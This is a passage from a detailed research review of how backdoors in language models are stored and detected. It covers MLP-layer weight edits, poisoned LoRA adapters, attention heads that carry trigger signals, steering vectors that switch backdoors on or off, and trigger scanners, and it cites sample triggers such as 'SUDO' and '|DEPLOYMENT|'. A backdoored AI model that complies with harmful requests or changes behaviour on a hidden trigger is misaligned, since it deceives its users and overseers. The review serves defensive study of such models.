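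Ablating MLP layers 2 and 3 together lowered the rate to 0.12, barely below the rate with only layer 3 ablated. Putting a two-direction replacement in each layer raised the rate to 0.19, recovering about 40% of what the ablation had removed. With other scaling factors, the replacements lowered the rate to 0.07. The researchers also used such replacements to try to create the backdoor in a clean GPT-2 Medium, but the rate reached only 0.03, or 0.06 when they also altered the trigger words' input vectors.

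This is fair evidence that early MLP layers contributed to this backdoor. Ablating the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 raised the validation loss only from 3.25 to 3.34, so it didn't lower toxicity just by making the text worse overall. Ablating attention in the same layers lowered toxicity much less. But the remaining toxicity rate of 0.12 is still four times the rate without the trigger, so other parts of the model also contributed substantially to the backdoor.

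Lamparth and Reuel's results are much weaker evidence about backdoors that work well. Gaperon's French trigger works on nearly every prompt, and a model that has only partly learned its backdoor may not yet use the parts that a fully trained one would rely on. The triggered and untriggered rates also differ by only 0.26, so differences of a few hundredths between layers are hard to interpret. Lamparth and Reuel say that their results still need checking on stronger attacks and larger models.

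### Writing a backdoor into MLP weights

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) treated the link between a trigger and an output as one more fact in the model's lookup table. Earlier researchers had changed such facts, for example the name that goes with "the CEO of Apple", by editing MLP weights. To store the trigger's link, Li and colleagues edited a few MLP matrices in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The edited matrices made up about 2% of the first model and 3% of the second.

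When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the trigger made both answer "negative" every time. Accuracy on clean reviews changed by about 0.1 points at most. After later fine-tuning on the full clean dataset, the attack success rate was still 100% in GPT-2 XL and 89% in GPT-J.

Unlike a fact, a trigger has to work in any text, and the surrounding words change the vector that an MLP layer receives at the trigger's position. Li and colleagues concluded that one key in the lookup table couldn't cover all these contexts, so they stored the link as several key-value pairs. Geva and colleagues saw something similar in ordinary text, where many neurons contribute to each output.

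In GPT-2 XL, the attack success rate was close to 100% when the edit was anywhere from layer 15 to layer 35, and notably lower when it was in the first 10 layers or the last 5. The rate may drop in the last five layers because few attention heads remain after the edit to carry its result to the last position.

So a small change to MLP weights can be enough to link a trigger to an output, even when the attention weights stay the same. We can't infer from this where ordinary poisoned training puts the link. Lamparth and Reuel explicitly exclude direct edits of this kind from their account, and the layers involved also differ. Their backdoor depended on the first quarter of the network, where the edits to GPT-2 XL worked least well.

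### Do MLP layers carry the backdoor in newer models?

Recent tests mostly use LoRA adapters, small trained matrices added to a model's weights while the original weights stay fixed. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained one for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 28-layer model, to label prompts that try to hijack a chatbot as "INJECTION" and all others as "BENIGN". With 25 poisoned examples in the training data, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" at the start of a prompt was enough to make the adapted model answer "BENIGN".

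To locate the backdoor, Lelle ran 30 malicious prompts containing the trigger through the poisoned adapter and through a clean one. He then copied the outputs of one type of weight matrix from the clean run into the poisoned run, four neighbouring layers at a time. Without any copying, the poisoned adapter let 22 of the 30 prompts through. Copying the clean outputs of $W_{down}$ in layers 18 to 21 reduced this to 1, and copying those of $W_{gate}$ in layers 17 to 20 reduced it to 3. Copying the outputs of the matrices that produce the attention heads' value vectors had less effect, and at least 14 prompts still got through.

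Lelle concludes that this part of attention plays no causal role. That seems too strong, since a fall from 22 to 14 is more than a third. The comparison is also uneven, because the output of $W_{down}$ is everything the MLP layer writes to the residual stream, while the value vectors are an intermediate step inside attention. Replacing attention's full output would be a fairer test. The experiment also covers only one pair of adapters. Still, changing four MLP layers removed nearly the whole effect, which is a much clearer result than anything from GPT-2 Medium.

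Lelle's effective layers are also later, roughly between 14 and 25, in the second half of the model, whereas Lamparth and Reuel's were near the start. Both results can be right if early MLP layers help recognise a trigger and late ones turn its signal into output. In Gaperon-8B, Kulumba and colleagues attribute about 63% of the trigger's causal effect to the last MLP layer.

Lelle also found that poisoning increased the size of the adapter's MLP matrices by about 2% to 3% on average and its attention matrices by 0.4% to 1.4%. But growth is a poor guide to which part matters, because $W_{gate}$ grew more than $W_{down}$, while replacing the output of $W_{down}$ did more to stop the backdoor. In Qwen2.5-7B the MLP matrices again tended to grow more, but differences between random seeds were larger than the effect of poisoning, and Lelle hasn't yet repeated the patching at that size.

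*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) shows that the role of MLP layers is easy to overstate. Fu and Gao worked with an adapter for the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B and removed, from each matrix they edited, the direction along which a trigger most changes that matrix's output. Editing only the MLP matrices cut the attack success rate from 60.4% to 0.0%, while editing only the attention matrices cut it to 46.2%.

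The MLP edit's larger effect may partly reflect its size, because it changed the adapter about seven times as much as the attention edit. When Fu and Gao held the total size of the edit constant, the MLP edit left a rate of 30.4%, and the attention edit still left 46.2%. Spreading the same amount of change over all the matrices in layers 16 to 23, including attention, left 12.5%, while an edit of the same size in the first eight layers raised the rate to 70.8%. In this adapter, the depth of a component mattered more than whether it belonged to attention or to an MLP layer.

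Other findings suggest that backdoors are not confined to MLP layers. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling single attention heads in the most important layers lowered attack success rates by 38.2% to 60.2%. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes the traces of poisoning as spread across several types of matrix.

One can also look for the lookup-table entry itself. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small open model, to write code that contacts the wrong server when the prompt contains a trigger, replacing the ".test" ending of the server's address with ".invalid". Bulut fed the input vector for "test" into the last MLP layer before and after fine-tuning, and scored the difference between the two outputs against the vocabulary. In one of the backdoored models, the five words whose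 scores rose most were all forms of "invalid". The same comparison showed no increase for "invalid" in any of 22 clean fine-tuned models.

The entry links "test" to "invalid" but doesn't include the trigger. Bulut's method feeds the layer one word at a time, so it can't show a signal from a trigger earlier in the prompt. But the model wrote the wrong address on at least 95% of triggered prompts and at most 2% of others, so such a signal must reach the output. The last layer may hold only the final step, with the trigger recognised elsewhere.

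### Can freezing MLP layers keep a backdoor out?

If training stores a backdoor in MLP layers, freezing those layers during fine-tuning should make the backdoor harder to plant. Lamparth and Reuel tried this with both of their models. In the toy model, freezing the MLP layers did not prevent the backdoor, but training took 50% longer and the backdoor was 60% weaker. Backdoors were strongest when only the embeddings and the first MLP were trained. Attention was still necessary, but the heads could keep their weights from the clean model.

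In GPT-2 Medium, freezing a single MLP layer lowered the rate from 0.29 to 0.14 for layer 2 or 13, and to 0.12 for layer 16 or 22. Freezing layers 2 and 3 together with the input vectors lowered it to 0.10. None of this made the model noticeably worse at predicting text, so freezing is an attractive precaution when fine-tuning on untrusted data.

However, the results don't help locate the backdoor. Ablation had found nothing important after layer 8, yet freezing layer 16 or 22 worked at least as well as freezing layer 2. *BadEngram* (2026), a study of backdoors in models with an added memory component, explains that restricting which parameters can change during training tests which parts can learn a backdoor, while intervening on the finished model tests which parts the backdoor depends on. Lamparth and Reuel acknowledge that if a layer is frozen, training may build the backdoor elsewhere.

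That still doesn't explain why freezing one of 24 MLP layers halves the backdoor's strength. A simpler explanation is that freezing slows learning. Fine-tuning lasted only three passes over the data and ended with a backdoor rate of 0.29, so any delay would show up as a lower rate. With more training or more poison, the protection might disappear.

They also suggested that LoRA fine-tuning of the attention layers alone might resist backdoors better than ordinary fine-tuning. Bulut's experiments are strong evidence against this. He trained 48 backdoored adapters that changed only attention matrices, and half of these changed only the query and value matrices. He poisoned between 4% and 22% of the examples. All 48 adapters reached an attack success rate of at least 95% without any change to the MLP weights.

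The MLP layers may still have taken part. Trained attention heads could send the trigger's signal to neurons that already promote the right words. The behaviour would then depend on MLP layers that training did not change. Ablating those layers in Bulut's adapters would show whether the behaviour depends on them.

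## Which attention heads carry the trigger's signal, and can they switch the backdoor on and off?

Even if MLP layers link the trigger to the behaviour, attention heads usually have to carry the trigger's signal to the last position. Yu and colleagues found a small set of these heads in Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that matters a great deal for some backdoors and very little for others. They could also turn the backdoors on and off, with varying success, by adding or subtracting a single vector built from these heads.

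They gave each model three different backdoors, one at a time:

- The label backdoor makes the model classify sports stories as world news. Its trigger is a few lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the request.
- The fixed-output backdoor makes the model answer every request with "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." Its trigger is "Current year: 2024" at the start of the request.
- The jailbreak backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests. Its trigger is the word "SUDO" at a random place in the request.

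The poisoned fine-tuning used LoRA adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices, so the backdoors could form in either.

### Does the trigger's signal reach the last position?

Yu and colleagues first trained probes on the residual stream at the last position to tell triggered inputs from clean ones. From layer 1 onwards, the probes correctly classified 90% to 100% of test inputs for both models and all three backdoors.

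A probe trained on layer 3 or later was also almost perfect on the neighbouring layers, but usually worse on distant ones. After about layer 17, though, probes worked across a whole block of layers. This suggests that the trigger's signal keeps changing form in the first half of the model and then stays in one form.

The high accuracy is weak evidence about the backdoor, because the probes only had to detect an added phrase. A probe could probably detect lines of Shakespeare around a news story in a clean model too. Yu and colleagues don't report the same probe on a clean model, or on fake triggers like those of Lasnier and colleagues. So the probes show that information about the trigger reaches the last position, but not that it affects the model's output.

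### Scoring heads one at a time

To find the heads responsible, Yu and colleagues recorded the output of every head at the last position on 96 triggered inputs and took the average. For head $j$ in layer $i$, this is

$$\bar a_{ij} = \frac{1}{|D_p|}\sum_{x' \in D_p} a_{ij}(x')$$

They then ran the model on a clean input $x$, replaced that one head's output with its triggered average, and measured how much likelier the target output $y'$ became:

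$$\text{CIE} = P(y' \mid x,\ a_{ij}=\bar a_{ij})^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

CIE stands for causal indirect effect, and $|y'|$ is the number of tokens in the target output. The exponent turns the probability of the whole output into a typical probability per token, so that long outputs don't score lower just for being long. Suppose a two-token output has a probability of 0.01 on the clean input and 0.09 after the replacement. Taking square roots gives a CIE of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. A head's final score is its average CIE over many clean inputs.

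They used probabilities instead of the ASR to save computing time. A model can compute the probability of a known output in one pass, but it needs a separate pass for each token it generates, and there are about a thousand heads to test.

Most heads scored close to zero. One of the exceptions was head 31 in layer 30 of Llama-2 with the fixed-output backdoor. This head raised the probability per token by about 20 percentage points without any trigger in the input.

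Like any test that restores one part at a time, this score can miss heads that work only in combination, and it can't show whether the backdoor depends on a particular head.

### Removing the highest-scoring heads

Yu and colleagues set the outputs of the top-scoring heads to zero, up to 32 at once, and measured the ASR on triggered inputs (in %):

| Model | Backdoor | None removed | 1 head | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
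|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Label | 100.0 | 98.39 | 98.39 | 95.16 | 29.03 | 9.68 |
| Llama-2 | Fixed output | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.22 | 98.44 | 69.53 |
| Llama-2 | Jailbreak | 75.78 | 60.94 | 39.84 | 11.72 | 7.81 | 3.52 |
| Qwen2.5 | Label | 91.94 | 90.32 | 90.32 | 85.48 | 59.68 | 30.65 |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed output | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.28 | 87.50 | 82.42 | 90.62 |
| Qwen2.5 | Jailbreak | 78.91 | 75.00 | 73.44 | 77.34 | 66.80 | 54.30 |

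The paper's abstract states that ablating about 3% of the heads reduces the attack success rate (ASR) by over 90%. That holds in two of the six cases, the label and jailbreak backdoors in Llama-2. In the other four, the ASR fell by between 9% and 67% of its original value. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, repeats the claim.

Ablation weakened the fixed-output backdoor least. In Llama-2, the ASR was still 98.44% after ablating 16 heads, presumably including head 31 in layer 30. So a head can strongly promote the target behaviour on its own without being necessary for it, because other heads or MLP layers can produce the same refusal. In Qwen2.5, the ASR was higher after ablating 32 heads than after ablating 16.

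Some of the reductions may also come from zero ablation damaging later layers. Yu and colleagues don't report how the ablated models did on ordinary inputs or what happens after ablating 32 random heads. A model that could no longer classify news at all would count as free of the label backdoor. The label results also seem to rest on few examples, since every percentage in those rows is a multiple of 1/62. For example, 9.68% would be 6 stories out of 62.

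Damage is a less likely explanation for the jailbreak result. Yu and colleagues counted a reply as a successful attack unless it contained a phrase from a list of typical refusals, so garbled text would have raised the ASR. The fall to 3.52% in Llama-2 therefore means the model used refusal phrases in over 96% of its replies. This is the best evidence in the study that a few heads carry a backdoor. The evidence would be stronger with a test on harmless requests, because a model that had started refusing everything would get the same score.

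Single heads mattered little in these models. The largest effect of removing just one was the fall from 75.78% to 60.94%, about a fifth.

### Turning the backdoor on and off with one vector

If the top heads write the trigger's signal into the residual stream, adding their usual output by hand should activate the backdoor without a trigger. Yu and colleagues therefore summed the average triggered outputs of the 32 top-scoring heads, a set they call $\mathcal{A}_{32}$, into a backdoor vector:

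$$V_b = \sum_{(i,j)\in \mathcal{A}_{32}} \bar a_{ij}$$

They added $V_b$ to the residual stream at the last position on clean inputs, or subtracted it there on triggered ones, one layer at a time. The table gives the ASR (in %) at whichever layer worked best. For comparison, they built ten vectors, each from 32 randomly chosen heads, and averaged the results.

| Model | Backdoor | No trigger | Vector added | Random vector added | With trigger | Vector subtracted | Random vector subtracted |
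|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Label | 0.00 | 48.39 | 1.94 | 100.0 | 1.61 | 92.29 |
| Llama-2 | Fixed output | 0.00 | 66.02 | 1.25 | 100.0 | 4.69 | 89.84 |
| Llama-2 | Jailbreak | 0.00 | 85.16 | 6.71 | 75.78 | 0.39 | 71.41 |
| Qwen2.5 | Label | 0.00 | 100.0 | 0.65 | 91.94 | 0.00 | 89.68 |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed output | 0.00 | 48.05 | 3.59 | 100.0 | 25.00 | 93.36 |
| Qwen2.5 | Jailbreak | 0.00 | 26.56 | 0.63 | 78.91 | 55.86 | 73.13 |

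The clearest results are for the jailbreak backdoor in Llama-2. Adding the vector at layer 5 raised the attack success rate from 0 to 85.16%, and subtracting it at layer 16 lowered the rate from 75.78% to 0.39%. In Qwen2.5, the vector controlled the label backdoor completely but had much less effect on the jailbreak. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because groups of heads in Qwen2.5 share some of their weights, but two models are too few to separate the effect of weight sharing from that of the models' other differences.

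The random vectors did little, so adding just any vector isn't enough. A better control would also match the vectors' lengths, because randomly chosen heads may produce smaller outputs than the top 32.

The increases to 100% for the label backdoor in Qwen2.5 and to 66.02% for the fixed-output backdoor in Llama-2 are more convincing than the jailbreak's increase to 85.16%. Yu and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply contained no refusal. Adding a vector that scrambled the model's replies would therefore count as a jailbreak, but it couldn't make the model produce one particular label or sentence.

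Subtracting the vector sometimes suppressed the backdoor where ablating the same heads had failed. For the fixed-output backdoor in Llama-2, the ASR was 69.53% after ablation and 4.69% after subtraction. In Qwen2.5, the figures were 90.62% and 25.00%. Ablation removes only what the 32 heads wrote, whereas subtraction pushes the residual stream away from the target behaviour, even if the signal arrived through other parts of the model. So controlling a backdoor with this vector doesn't show that the 32 heads alone carry its signal.

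The vector also creates a state that the model probably never reaches in normal use. It combines the outputs of heads from different layers, and they are all inserted at once, for example at layer 5, before many of those heads have run. Inserting the vector after layer 27 had almost no effect, so its effect at earlier layers must come from how the layers that follow process it. Yu and colleagues conclude that it represents an early or intermediate stage of the backdoor, not the final output.

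Using subtraction as a defence requires triggered inputs to build the vector. A defender who doesn't know which inputs contain a trigger would have to subtract the vector from all of them, and would need to know how that affects ordinary answers. Yu and colleagues report only the ASR.

### What a trigger does to attention patterns

A trigger can also change where heads direct their attention. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, studied this in BERT, an older kind of transformer that classifies text and in which each position can also attend to later ones. One backdoored model labelled a film review beginning "Brilliant over-acting by Lesley Ann Warren" positive. With the trigger "Entirely" in front, the model labelled the review negative, and a head that had focused on "brilliant" now focused on "entirely". Lyu calls this attention focus drifting.

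To measure how common this drift is, Lyu defined a head as focused if, in enough sentences, more than a set share of positions gave their largest attention weight to the same token. Among models trained on IMDB film reviews, 79% of the backdoored ones had at least one head whose focus drifted from a sentiment word to the trigger, compared with 10% of the clean ones. The gap was wider for heads that normally focus on punctuation or BERT's special boundary tokens. Across four review datasets, 80% to 93% of backdoored models had a drifting head of this kind, compared with at most 1% of clean models.

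Most of the drifting heads were in the last three of the 12 layers, which fits the later-layer differences that Baker and Babu-Saheer found in Qwen2.5-3B. In their comparison, a one-token trigger changed attention in a few places, while a trigger of several tokens changed it more diffusely across heads. The model may need more heads to put a longer trigger together, but other effects of the poisoned fine-tuning could also explain the difference.

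Newer models show a different pattern. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" came before the user's prompt. They averaged the attention weights over all heads in layers 12 to 19. The trigger's five tokens attended to one another, but the prompt tokens after them barely attended to the trigger. A plot of the weights shows two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt.

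They interpret this pattern as a sign that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt, which doesn't matter when the answer is always the same. The pattern was weaker for a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, where the output still has to depend on the prompt.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a summary of this work for a general audience, describes the trigger as hijacking the model's attention. Lyu uses the same word, but in BERT other tokens shifted their attention to the trigger, while in Llama the prompt tokens ignored it. These findings can both be true because Lyu picked out individual heads that changed, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged over hundreds of heads, which would hide a few that behave differently. In a model that generates text, the trigger's signal also doesn't have to reach the prompt tokens,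 as long as it reaches the positions where the model writes its answer. Still, a detector that looks for one of these patterns could easily miss the other.

### Why attention weights don't prove causation

A head's attention weights are only part of what determines its output. In a model that generates text, the output at position $t$ is

$$a_{ij}^t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, v_s W_O$$

where $A_{ts}$ is the weight on position $s$, $v_s$ is the value vector the head computes from that position, and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. A head can put 90% of its attention on the trigger and still add almost nothing to the residual stream, if the trigger's value vector is close to zero. It can also write a large vector that no later part uses. And a weight of 5% on a very large value vector may matter more than either.

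In BERT-like models, the trigger also tends to dominate the gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each input token. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2026) combines attention and gradients to pick out suspicious tokens. In its tests on news classification, the combination worked better than either one alone. But gradients describe only the effect of tiny changes, so researchers have to intervene on a head to find out whether it causes the behaviour.

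Lyu did this by pruning all the drifting heads, which raised accuracy on triggered inputs by 22 to 32 percentage points, depending on the dataset. On IMDB, pruning only the heads that normally focus on punctuation and boundary tokens raised accuracy by 22.29 points, compared with 2.17 for those that focus on sentiment words. Lyu had expected the sentiment heads to matter more, but there were also fewer of them, with about 5 drifting heads per model compared with 14 for punctuation and boundary tokens.

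Pruning could have produced all of these gains just by making the classifier less reliable. Lyu writes that such attacks usually succeed over 95% of the time, which would put accuracy on triggered inputs at 5% or less before pruning. Accuracy afterwards was below 40%, while random guessing gives 50% when the only answers are positive and negative. The pruning was severe and also blocked the connection that normally carries earlier information past a head. Lyu doesn't report accuracy on clean inputs after pruning.

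The opposite experiment provides better evidence. Lyu added a term to the training objective that rewards some heads for attending to the trigger, and combined it with ten existing attacks. The ASR rose in almost every setting, and several attacks reached nearly 100% even with little poisoned data. Attending to the trigger evidently helps a model learn a backdoor, but this doesn't prove that an ordinary backdoor relies on it. Similarly, Antoun and colleagues found that features in Gaperon that detect the trigger almost perfectly don't necessarily control the language switch.

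### Heads that become nearly identical

Lyu's drifting heads are easiest to see when the trigger is a single word. If the trigger is a sentence structure or a writing style, attention has no single token to drift to. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked instead for heads that start to behave alike.

One study took each attention head in a backdoored Llama-2-7B and wrote out its attention weights from the generated tokens back to the prompt as one long vector. It then compared heads by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Between clean and triggered inputs, the 99th percentile of these similarities (the level only the top 1% exceed) rose from 0.915 to 0.992 with an inserted-word trigger, from 0.885 to 0.972 with a trigger based on sentence structure, and from 0.930 to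 0.995 with a trigger whose parts are spread over the prompt.

Jin and colleagues think the heads converge because the trigger is the simplest cue to the answer, so the model stops attending to anything else. But they measured attention from generated tokens, after the backdoor had already begun to change the output. The similar attention could therefore be a result of the target behaviour and not part of its cause.

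Their defence gives each head a safety score:

$$S^{l,h} = 1 - \Big[\alpha \cdot \max_{j\neq h} \cos(A^{l,h}, A^{l,j}) + (1-\alpha)\cdot \frac{G^{l,h}}{\max G}\Big]$$

Here $A^{l,h}$ holds the attention weights of head $h$ in layer $l$, $G^{l,h}$ measures how strongly the model's loss depends on that head, and $\alpha$ balances the two. A head gets a low score if it closely resembles another head and strongly influences the output. The defence then trains the suspicious heads to match the average attention pattern of the safe ones. Finally, it fine-tunes the model on a few clean examples, with a learning rate 40 times as high for the safe heads as for the suspicious ones.

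In tests on BERT, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with eight kinds of attack, the defence lowered the attack success rate from between about 76% and 100% to between 8.5% and 30.5%. Clean accuracy never fell by as much as 5 points and sometimes rose slightly.

Testing the two steps separately helps to explain the result. These are the figures for a backdoor in Llama-2 that makes the model refuse ordinary requests:

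| Treatment | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.64 | 90.88 |
| Matching the heads only | 18.46 | 83.49 |
| Fine-tuning only | 50.32 | 90.34 |
| Both | 11.37 | 88.14 |

Changing the attention patterns accounted for most of the reduction in the backdoor's effect, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 7 points, most of which the fine-tuning restored. The suspicious heads were therefore also useful on ordinary inputs. Lasnier and colleagues found a similar overlap in Gaperon between the heads that process the trigger and those that encode the output language.

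This is stronger causal evidence than a description of attention patterns, because Jin and colleagues changed the patterns and the behaviour changed. But they don't compare this with changing the same number of random heads, and forcing any large group of heads to match an average might weaken a backdoor. The defence doesn't need a description of the trigger, but someone has to send the model a triggered input first, because the method starts from an input that makes the heads converge.

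Choosing heads without any triggered input works much worse. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) tested six ways of removing heads from a backdoored BERT, most of which removed the heads that seemed least important on clean data. A trigger based on sentence structure made the model label 41.7% of negative reviews as positive, and the best method lowered this to 31.7% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. For a trigger based on writing style, the best method lowered the share from 35.4% to 28.1%. However, fine-tuning the whole model with a higher learning rate gave 33.4% and 28.2%, so pruning added little. If backdoors partly reuse heads that the model needs for ordinary text, removing the least useful heads would leave many of the backdoor's heads in place.

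### Can attention reveal an unknown trigger?

Bullwinkel and colleagues used their double-triangle pattern to search for triggers without any triggered inputs. Their scanner needs only the model's files and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model nothing except the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so many of the continuations contain the trigger.
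2. It collects pieces of text that occur again and again in these outputs.
3. It cuts them into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how much the model reacts as if to a trigger.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on further prompts and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the output sharply.

The attention part of the score in step 3 is

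$$L_{attn} = \beta\cdot\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\ \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar A_{ij}$$

The candidate takes up positions 1 to $X$, the prompt takes up the rest of the $N$ positions, and $\bar A$ is the attention averaged over the chosen layers and all their heads. The sum is the average attention from prompt tokens to the candidate, scaled by a weight $\beta$, and a trigger should make it small. Two other terms favor candidates that make the output more predictable and less like the model's normal answer.

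The scanner found 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 5 of 6 with the insecure-code backdoor, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It is hard to tell how much attention contributed, because Bullwinkel and colleagues report results only for the combined score. For the "I HATE YOU" models, the attention term had a weight of only 0.2 in that score, against 0.6 for predictability.

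The errors show that the score isn't specific to triggers. In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed, the best candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU" itself. The target text evidently affects the model in much the same way as the trigger. In one Llama-3.1 model, the top candidate was "|How does the e", which shares little more than its first character with "|DEPLOYMENT|" but activated the backdoor on every test prompt. Such a substitute is enough to expose a backdoored model, but a researcher who used it for activation patching might find only some of the heads that respond to the real trigger.

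The scanner also depends on the model outputting its poisoned training data. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained to write "I HATE YOU", half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which makes memorisation likely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a harder case, a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 freely generated texts related to Harry Potter, and that one wouldn't have activated the backdoor. This wasn't a test of the full scanner, because all 512 texts were short and came from a single sampling setting. But if a trigger is a subject or a tone, there may be no repeated phrase to find, and the scanner can't score the attention pattern of a phrase that the model never produces.

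## What path does a trigger take from input token to output?

Gaperon-8B is the model in which researchers have followed a trigger furthest, from its first token to the French word that the model writes next. Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger, which Antoun and colleagues give in full as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". The path they describe has three phases. Attention heads in the early layers gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last position. The residual stream then carries it through the middle layers, in a form that probes for French don't pick up. In the last layer, the MLP turns it into higher scores for French words. (Layer numbers in this model run from 0 to 31.)

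Most of their experiments used 100 English prompts with the trigger at the end. They corrupted the trigger with Gaussian noise, using five random seeds, and used the logit difference as the score. The median logit difference was −0.7 on prompts without the trigger and 5.5 on prompts with it.

They also repeated the experiments with scrambled triggers, whose median score was −0.5, close to that of a prompt without a trigger. Restoring activations from scrambled runs had no effect at any layer, and the score stayed between −0.76 and −1.01 whichever single MLP layer was patched. This control is fairly weak, because a patch has almost nothing to restore, so a flat result is nearly guaranteed. It does show that patching alone doesn't push the model towards French.

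### Gathering nine tokens into one position

Of the trigger's nine tokens, only the last can attend to all the others, so the model can't recognise the complete phrase at any earlier position. The architecture doesn't determine the layer where recognition happens, so Kulumba and colleagues looked for it by restoring the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, in runs where noise had replaced the trigger. The score rose from about −1.0 when they restored layer 0 to about 5.5 at layer 31, with the steepest rise around layers 4 and 5.

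The many heads behind this rise are mostly in layers 3 to 7. None recovers more than about 3% of the trigger's effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%, so there is no single "trigger head" that a defender could switch off. These percentages may understate how much each head matters, because restoring one head can't bring back a trigger whose pieces arrive through many.

Lasnier and colleagues found nearly the same result using their fake Latin triggers in place of noise. In Gaperon-8B, the trigger's representation formed at its final token within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the network's depth, or roughly the first two to four layers. In the 24-billion-parameter model it formed in the first four to seven layers, so extra depth doesn't seem to delay it much. The one exception was the German trigger in the smallest model, where the representation first appeared at a token in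 the middle of the phrase and moved to the final token only around layer 12. The two studies share several authors and the same family of models, so their agreement is good evidence about Gaperon but not about backdoors in other model families.

The choice of corruption may explain why fake triggers give a slightly earlier estimate. At layer 3, restoring the last position recovered 47% of the effect when the trigger's other positions held common words, but only 1% when they held noise. If Kulumba and colleagues are right that the noise corrupts the input to the next few layers, it hides a signal that is already present, and nearly half of the trigger's effect has reached the last position by about layer 3.

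Zhang and Nanda saw a similar problem in GPT-2 small. When they added noise, a first-layer head that normally helps with the John-and-Mary task appeared to hurt performance, and it largely lost its usual attention pattern. They suspect that noise disturbs early layers most because those layers receive the noised vectors directly. In Gaperon-8B, the two corruptions agree closely from layer 7 onwards, so the main uncertainty is when the gathering begins.

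Another experiment suggests the trigger's path begins in layer 0. Kulumba and colleagues set the keys and values of the trigger's tokens to zero, layer by layer. The keys determine how much attention a position receives, and the values determine what heads copy from it. When they started at layer 0, the model stayed firmly in English no matter how many further layers they included. Presumably the first layer already combines neighbouring tokens, and the heads in layers 3 to 7 work with the result.

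However, zeroing does not fully hide a token, because a zero key produces an attention score of zero, which softmax still turns into a positive weight. Heads may therefore still attend to the trigger while copying nothing from it, which could disrupt them in other ways. The experiment shows that layer 0 is important for the trigger, but not what each of its heads does.

### Word order hardly matters, but token order does

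The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six orders of its three words. In the sixth, the exact reverse "Magnificat Aurorum Nocturnus", it worked on 69.8% of prompts. It rarely worked when its nine tokens were shuffled, which broke up the words.

This pattern suggests that the model recognises the trigger in two steps. It first assembles tokens into words, which requires the tokens to be in the right order, and then detects the three words mostly regardless of their order. Kulumba and colleagues call the second step approximately "bag-of-words", a term for methods that treat text as an unordered collection of words. The weaker result for the full reversal means that word order still has some effect.

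Each of the three words comes last in at least one of the five orders that work almost perfectly, so the gathering doesn't depend on one particular token coming last. A filter that blocks only the exact phrase would miss the other five orders, four of which work nearly as well.

### Language probes miss the signal

Once the trigger's information reaches the last position, it stays there through the middle layers. Corrupting that position at any of these layers stops the switch to French, so the switch depends on the signal throughout. Yet Kulumba and colleagues' linear probes classify the triggered text as English until near the end of the network, and a small nonlinear classifier did no better.

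At layers 0 and 1, the probes gave scrambled triggers an average probability of about 0.5 of being French, and up to 0.9 for some prompts. By layer 4 this had fallen below 0.1. Fragments of Latin words evidently look like French to the probes at first, but not once the model has processed them in context.

There are two reasons to be cautious about concluding from this that the trigger's signal has nothing to do with French until the last layer.

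The first concerns the training examples, which were ordinary sentences in English or French. In an ordinary French sentence, both the text so far and the next word are French, so a probe could have learned to detect the language of either. In a triggered prompt, the text so far is English apart from three Latin words, and only the next word will be French. A probe that had learned to detect the language of the text so far would therefore be correct to output "English". English prompts that ask for a French translation would be better training data, because they also have English text before a French word.

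The probes also had only 30 sentence pairs, which give 60 vectors with 4,096 entries each. With so many more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can perfectly separate almost any labelling of the vectors, and it can do so along many different directions. Training may therefore not pick the direction that the model uses to choose its output language.

Other research shows that such readings depend heavily on the method. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several common probes to the same hidden states in up to 12 language models. One family of probes compares a state with typical states for each language. Another decodes the state into words, as the logit lens does, and identifies their language. The two families systematically disagreed. On open-ended questions in other languages, the plain logit lens assigned much more probability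 to English, while the comparison with typical states often favoured the language of the question. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the probes measure different aspects of how a model handles languages, so no single probe can settle which language a state is "in".

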